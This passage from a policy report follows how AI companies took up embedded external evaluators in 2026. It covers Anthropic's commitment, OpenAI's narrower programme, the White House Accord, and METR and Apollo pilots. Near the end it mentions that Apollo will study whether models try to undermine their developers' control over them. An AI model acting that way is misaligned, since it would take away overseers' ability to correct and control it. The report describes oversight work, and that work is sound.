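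OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September, although no law yet required the practice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this as a response to Anthropic's commitment. Altman's pledge is the clearest example so far of a rival quickly following Anthropic on a specific and demanding practice.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to voluntary measures on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA attended the meeting. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic, and self-policing.

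Anthropic's commitment therefore came at least two weeks before the Accord. The company's example may have influenced the White House, but the timing does not establish that. The attack on Hugging Face had alarmed the whole industry, so officials had their own reason to ask for outside checks. The Accord is also less demanding than Anthropic's commitment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the signatories as pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could do that by hiring an auditor for a few weeks, without giving anyone the access of an employee.

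The idea did not begin with Anthropic either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that several people and organisations, including METR, had already argued that testing only the finished model was not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, and much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures. In 2025 the EU Code had also called for signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. As with the first RSP, people outside the AI companies made much of the argument, and Anthropic was the first company to adopt the practice.

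Anthropic began to carry out its promise in October by giving a team from METR employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, but that Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings. METR will publish its results, so readers should eventually be able to judge how useful the access was.

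OpenAI took a month longer and offered less. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They receive some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. METR, for example, will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the programme much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

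Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to work inside OpenAI for four months, under rules that limit what they can see. They will study whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish anything it learns only by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. It may, however, tell readers when OpenAI has refused and how that limits its conclusions.

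These are real concessions, and no law forced OpenAI to make them. A team that can describe its own restrictions is also much more useful than one that must pretend to have seen everything. But Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. Within two months, the company could measure itself against an official standard that was weaker than the one it had accepted in response to Anthropic.

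The White House is considering whether to make the Accord binding. If it does without raising the standard, companies will have to accept some kind of outside audit, but only their own promises will commit them to giving evaluators the same access as employees.
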